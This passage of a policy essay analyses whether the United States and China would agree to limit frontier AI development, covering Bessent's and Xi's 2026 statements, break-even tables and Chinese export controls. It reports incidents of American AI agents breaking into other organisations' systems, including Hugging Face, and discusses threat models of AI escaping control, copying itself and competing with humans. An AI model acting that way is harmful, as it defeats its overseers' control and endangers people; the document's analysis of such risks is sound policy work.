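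If Trump's successor used the power without a deal, the United States would stop alone, which is the outcome Bessent warns about. The act would be more useful as part of an offer in which the American limit took effect once China had accepted its own.

A serious incident could change the administration's position faster than a vote in Congress could, but the events of July did not persuade Trump. The response would depend on the type of incident. If criminals used an American model to shut down a power grid, Washington would probably restrict access to models, as it did in June. If a Chinese model did the damage, officials would have another argument for staying ahead. The strongest argument for mutual restraint would come from an American system that escaped its developer's control and caused harm that nobody could blame on faulty settings or a foreign enemy.

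The lead could also shrink. In April, Bessent put it at only three to six months, according to Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. By October, he described Chinese models as 80 to 90 percent as powerful as American ones. In the break-even example, if the leader's confidence in winning falls from 80 to 65 percent, it wants a deal that uses up its lead once the risk reaches 19 percent, instead of 29 percent.

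A shrinking lead would weaken Trump's objection to giving up a victory, since he would no longer expect one, but it would not weaken Bessent's. A close race also makes cheating more tempting, so even if the United States wanted a deal more, it might trust it less. The administration's first response to Chinese progress has been to tighten chip controls, which is easier than making a deal if it works. Leaders also tend to notice late that they have lost a lead, and a government that still believed it was ahead would keep refusing limits.

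### The case for refusing, and a reply

A defender of the administration could believe that the risk of losing control of AI is real but small, and that more careful engineering can reduce it. American companies can already slow down if they are worried, and the government can block a release, as it did in June. A national pause would go much further and use up a lead that may be only a few months long, and nobody yet knows how to check whether China is improving its algorithms in secret.

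China has also released models that are nearly as capable as American ones, and anyone can download them. Bessent complains that people can import them anywhere in the world without guardrails. An American pause would leave those models in circulation and the United States with weaker tools to defend against them. Bessent wants more effort to go into protecting critical systems, which would help against Chinese models, criminals and runaway American agents. He calls his approach "safe acceleration".

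The companies' motives also give officials reason for caution. Sacks accused Amodei of wanting rules that would protect the leading companies from newer rivals. If the companies found their unreleased models frightening, he wrote, they should "stop pretending" that they needed anyone's permission to slow down. Trump made nearly the opposite accusation. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The two suspicions are hard to reconcile, but either would make an official hesitate before taking the companies' advice.

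Most of this is an argument against stopping alone. Amodei has instead asked for a slowdown that starts among companies and democratic governments, followed by negotiations with China. The United States could offer to accept a limit once inspectors confirmed that China was keeping the same one, and American companies could keep training until then. If Beijing refused, the United States would have lost little, and Bessent would have evidence for his claim that the Chinese won't pause.

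An offer would carry some risk. China could use the negotiations to demand looser chip controls, which Roytburg describes as one of Xi's main requests, or could pretend to be interested in the hope that American voters would force a slowdown anyway. Washington could limit both dangers by keeping the chip controls in place until inspections began and by setting an expiry date for the offer.

Bessent's advice to the companies also conflicts with his reason for refusing. He says the United States can't pause because China won't, yet he tells Anthropic and OpenAI that they can stop whenever they like. Each of them also has a rival that may not stop. They could solve this problem by agreeing to slow down together, but competition law may forbid it, so they do need the government's permission, despite what Sacks says. Amodei has asked Washington for an antitrust waiver. The government could grant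 one without giving anything up while the companies worked out terms, but before they acted it would have to decide whether it could tolerate an American slowdown without China.

Holding the companies liable for harm cannot replace limits. The threat of lawsuits may make a developer more careful about a hacking tool that could cost its customers billions of dollars. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed a country, so the threat is least effective against the greatest dangers. Similarly, better defences would help against the open Chinese models that Bessent worries about now, but perhaps not against a future system that was better at finding flaws than its human opponents were at repairing them.

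The United States also has more to offer now than it may have later. It can propose freezing its lead over China only while it has one, and Bessent's estimate suggests that the lead could disappear within months. If he is right that the lead makes Beijing willing to negotiate, waiting will weaken his negotiating position.

This reply should persuade an official who thinks the danger is real and that China can't be trusted. It would not persuade Trump, because he does not accept that there is a danger worth making sacrifices to avoid. Neither better inspections nor a promise from Xi would change his mind about that.

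## Whether China would limit itself if it led

Xi Jinping speaks more readily than Trump about keeping AI under human control, but China is behind, and a country that is behind gives up less by calling for caution. In the earlier break-even example, a state that expected to lose the race preferred a deal even if it saw no danger in racing. Even a sincere Chinese offer to stop today would therefore be weak evidence of what China would do if it led.

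Xi has not made such an offer. He did not ask any country to stop or slow the training of more capable models in either of his main statements on AI in 2026. This is a little surprising, since a trailing country that expected AGI to decide the balance of power, and expected to lose, should want the race stopped. Chinese leaders may doubt that AGI is decisive, expect to catch up, or fear that a halt would leave them permanently second. They might also hold back in the lead if they doubt that AGI is decisive, but they probably wouldn't if they are waiting to catch up.

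### What Xi and the state media have said

Xi gave his fullest statement in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, at the conference where China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, its new body for international AI governance. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". In the Chinese text, he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control. He did not suggest slowing AI down, and compared it to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

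In the same passage as his appeal for human control, Xi urged countries to oppose "placing one country's security over that of others" in AI, presumably with American export controls in mind. He was asking for safer AI and fewer restrictions on China at the same time.

He repeated the message at the White House on 24 September. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under control. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), adds that each should play to its strengths instead of guarding against the other. Xi wanted them to continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse. The account mentions no limit on development.

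Yuyuan Tantian, the social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, was more specific on 30 August. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the account set two conditions for substantive talks. The two sides must jointly separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States must prove that its own companies are subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. Officials often use the account to signal their thinking, but its posts do not bind them to a negotiating position.

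The first condition is hard for a restraint deal to meet, because limiting frontier development affects both safety and competition. If the Chinese government wanted a deal, it could use the condition to agree on which capabilities were dangerous, but if it didn't, it could dismiss any proposed limit as an attempt to hold China back.

The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that Washington has mostly met the second condition. The government restricted American models in June, state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. But the federal government keeps its review framework secret, so Beijing can still object that outsiders can't check the rules.

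The think tank also quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. The proposal comes closer to a limit than anything Xi has said, though regulating a capability could mean restricting who may use it rather than its development. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that China has not publicly stated a clear agenda for the talks, which lets the United States propose most of the topics.

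### What "loss of control" means in Chinese

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that the Shanghai speech contains Xi's first known mention of loss of control (*shikong*, 失控) in connection with AI specifically. He had raised it in January about future technologies in general. But Chinese officials have long used "controllable" to mean several things, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati thinks it is unclear whether they share the worry about misalignment common among Western AI safety researchers.

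Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), by the military law scholar Li Qiang, found no established definition in Chinese of an AI system being "out of control". Li proposes that a system is out of control if it does not operate according to human aims, or if humans cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. Under the first condition, a misaligned system would count as out of control even if its operators could still switch it off.

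Li quotes the official AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which describes a far more dramatic danger, that AI might suddenly leap in intelligence, acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The framework also applies *shikong* to knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which extremists might obtain from a model. A separate white paper uses the term for an AI agent that departs from its intended behaviour because of a badly specified goal or a failure to manage its resources.

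Developers can keep weapons knowledge from terrorists by filtering what a model learns and what it tells users, and they can test agents before release. Neither measure requires a limit on how capable models become, but a government that expected a sudden leap in intelligence would have a reason to stop training before it happened. Chinese officials have written down this danger, which could justify a deal to limit development. However, the measures Li quotes from the framework are guardrails, monitoring, emergency response and regular tests by developers, with no limit on capability.

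### Why Beijing might hold back

The Communist Party wants to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The Center for American Progress considers this a selfish reason for Beijing to discuss limits. The same reason would apply to a Chinese system at least as much as to an American one.

The Party seems less worried that open models will help dissidents. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that getting online in China involves several layers of identity checks and surveillance. Running the best models at full capacity can also require millions of dollars' worth of hardware, so anyone who used one to organise a revolt would probably leave a trail. Webster thinks officials are more likely to restrict open releases over a danger to Chinese computer systems.

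Jobs are a growing concern too. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, asked small groups of influential people in Chinese AI policy to rank the risks that worried them most over the next decade. They ranked employment sixth of seven in early 2024 and second in early 2026. The groups were too small to represent Chinese officials as a whole. Fear of unemployment is also a better argument for slowing the adoption of AI in offices and factories than for stopping the training of new models.

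If Beijing decided to limit frontier development, it could probably do so more easily than Washington could. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) describes four years of increasingly detailed Chinese regulation, including mandatory registration and testing of models. The rules began with control of online information and now extend to companion chatbots and AI agents. Sheehan says they did not dramatically slow innovation, so officials have some reason to think they can regulate AI without losing the race.

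China would have to change its registration system to enforce a restraint deal, though. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes in DigiChina's forum that China still emphasises the safety of applications and places only modest requirements on the underlying models. A regulator who tests a chatbot before its public release may know nothing about a more capable model the company is training or using internally.

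The Center for American Progress thinks the Party probably sees the greatest risk in an American laboratory rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors, and believes its own laboratories are under control. The disclosures of July 2026 would support that belief, since the models that broke into other organisations' systems were American. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that Chinese officials are also deeply worried that Washington might deliberately use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese interests.

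Someone who believes this has good reason to want American companies to slow down, but little reason to stop Chinese ones. If American systems are the ones likely to escape, China makes the world safer by getting ahead of them. If Mythos is a weapon, China needs a Mythos of its own, as Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, has said. Beijing might still accept a limit on itself in exchange for an American one, but it would have no safety reason of its own to keep the deal.

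Similarly, Matt Sheehan would walk away from talks in which China offered more safety work in return for looser chip controls, because he thinks AI safety requires a sustained desire to solve the problem. This objection applies more strongly to a promise of better safety research than to a cap on training, because inspectors could at least check compliance with a cap, whatever the signatory's motives.

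### Why Beijing might refuse

Chinese commentators suspect that American proposals for control are designed to keep China behind. Yuyuan Tantian called them an attempt to make China accept "an order partly defined by American companies". Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticizes Anthropic's *2028* paper for advising Washington to slow China down instead of advocating cooperation. Anthropic did ask for a larger American lead, so the suspicion has some basis. In the models described earlier, a follower has good reason to distrust a pause that preserves the leader's advantage.

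Xiao Qian does not expect this distrust to disappear soon. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao writes that sweeping agreements may be unrealistic and recommends technical exchanges and joint exercises. Sheehan thinks binding agreements are probably impossible now and expects each government to act on safety only as far as it thinks its own security requires.

A limit could also endanger what China gains from open models. Developers around the world build on them. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face in March. Wide adoption helps developers improve the models, which then attract more users. Webster adds that open releases bring Chinese start-ups investment and talent, and put pressure on American companies' high prices. Open releases also suit companies with too few chips to serve many users while training their next model.

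Chinese officials can also defend open models on safety grounds. Xiao recalls that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. A deal that stopped such releases would deprive both defenders and attackers of a useful tool.

Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) notes that the Chinese government set out a plan in 2017 to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. In Shanghai, Xi called AI a new engine of economic growth. A country can lead in AI innovation and use AI to grow its economy without building AGI, but a low ceiling on capability would make both harder.

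According to Xiao, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai have both recently discussed AGI in public, emphasising safety evaluation and responsible deployment. If their companies took the lead, officials would hear about AGI from people who had just proved sceptics of Chinese technology wrong.

### If China drew level, and then ahead

Suppose Chinese leaders come to expect AGI, and think an American AGI would have a 20 percent chance of escaping control but a Chinese one only 2 percent. As in the break-even example, they value victory at 100, defeat at −50 and a catastrophe at −100. A deal that removes the danger and preserves the present balance of power is worth 20 to them.

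| China's position | Its chance of winning | Value of racing if a Chinese AGI has a 2% risk | Value of racing if a Chinese AGI has a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | 20% | −29 | −36 |
| Level | 50% | 18 | 0 |
| Ahead | 80% | 65 | 36 |

When China is behind or level, it prefers the deal to racing, whether it trusts its own engineers or fears its own systems as much as American ones. The difference is small when the countries are level and China trusts its engineers. Once China is ahead, it refuses the deal. It would still accept a deal that preserved its lead, which is worth 60, if it feared its own systems as much as American ones, but not if it trusted its own engineers.

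A government that trusts its own laboratories sees the race as safer once it takes the lead. In this example, Beijing's estimate of the overall chance of catastrophe falls from 16 percent when it is behind to 6 percent when it is ahead, only because a Chinese system is more likely to come first. The fear that could lead China to negotiate today would therefore weaken just as its restraint became valuable.

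Beijing would accept a limit while ahead only if it feared its own AI. With the risk from the American system still at 20 percent, it would accept a deal that preserved its lead once it put the risk from its own system above 5 percent. It would accept a deal that used up its lead only if it put that risk above 30 percent. This second threshold would fall if Beijing doubted that AGI was decisive. If it valued victory at only 40 and defeat at 0, a risk of 7 percent would be enough to make it give up its lead. China would therefore be much easier to restrain if it took the lead while still treating AI mainly as a tool for industry than if it had come to expect AGI by then.

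If China led, the Party would still want to stay in power, and this might become a stronger reason for caution. The world's most capable system would be running in a Chinese data centre, so an accident would probably begin in China. Officials might also trust their laboratories less after looking at them more closely. In Bessent's October account, an incident involving the Chinese model Kimi helped to change minds in Beijing, which suggests that this trust is not fixed.

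If China led, its suspicion of American rules would matter less, because it could propose a limit that preserved its lead. Washington would then have to decide whether to trust China. China would also be less afraid of an attack with American AI, although fear could still drive it to race if the United States were catching up quickly.

Chinese companies might or might not keep releasing open models if they led. A leading company with enough chips can earn more by selling access to its best model than by giving it away. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, expects rising training costs to tempt Chinese companies to sell access instead. The state could supervise closed models more easily, but the companies would depend more on selling each new generation, so they would lose more if development were halted.

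*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes Chinese policy as alternating between growth and control, depending on how Beijing views its economy and how capable it thinks its technology is compared with other countries'. Lu observes that officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and that their language changed as the models approached the frontier. A lead might therefore bring more caution than the table suggests. But Lu leaves open whether the change is opportunistic, since a country that wants to lead the world on AI has to address other countries' fears.

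### Signs that Beijing would limit itself

Restrictions on open models are the sign with the most evidence so far. In May, according to The Straits Times, a group of Chinese legal experts proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and either a ban on public release or a restriction to domestic use for the most sensitive frontier models. By early July, the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on overseas access to the best models, including unreleased ones.

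On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology. They could not export large models trained on data China classes as "core", and exports of those trained on "important" data would be restricted. Yuyuan Tantian said that most AI technology would remain free to export, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and been cleared to release models openly and license them abroad.

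These rules limit where a model may be sent, so a company could obey all of them and still train the most capable system. They also don't cover access over the internet. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could still use a controlled model through a website or app while the company kept the underlying technology in China. This exemption suggests that officials mainly worry about losing technology to foreigners, although keeping a model on Chinese servers would also let its developer watch for misuse and shut it down.

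AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links the proposal to national security and competition with Washington. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) gave a similar explanation for the July meetings, that Beijing wanted the kind of control over frontier models that the American government already exercised. If so, both governments are moving to restrict access to their best models, but neither has limited how capable those models may become.

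If China banned one of its own best models as too dangerous, that would be stronger evidence. Beijing has not faced much of a test yet. It allowed Moonshot to release Kimi K3, but British and American testers found that model far weaker at hacking than the best American ones. The next Chinese model that can break into well-defended systems will force officials to weigh the benefits of openness against the danger to their own networks. Even then, a ban on release would show fear of misuse more clearly than fear of losing control.

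Halting a training run would be better evidence of the second fear, because the company would be giving up capability. OpenAI and Anthropic briefly halted training runs for safety reasons in 2026, but no Chinese developer is publicly known to have done so. Alibaba instead announced progress on self-improving models about two months after Xi warned of loss of control. A Chinese laboratory could have paused in secret, but that would not reassure Washington.

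Beijing could also extend registration from finished products to large training runs, or report an accident at a Chinese laboratory before foreigners discovered it. Either step would suggest that officials thought their own companies could lose control of a model.

China could show most clearly that it would limit itself as leader by offering, while it is still behind, to accept a ceiling somewhat above the present frontier, with inspections that would continue if it took the lead. It might change its mind once it was in front, as the table suggests. But by then foreign inspectors would be working in Chinese data centres, and Beijing would have to expel them before it could openly break the deal.
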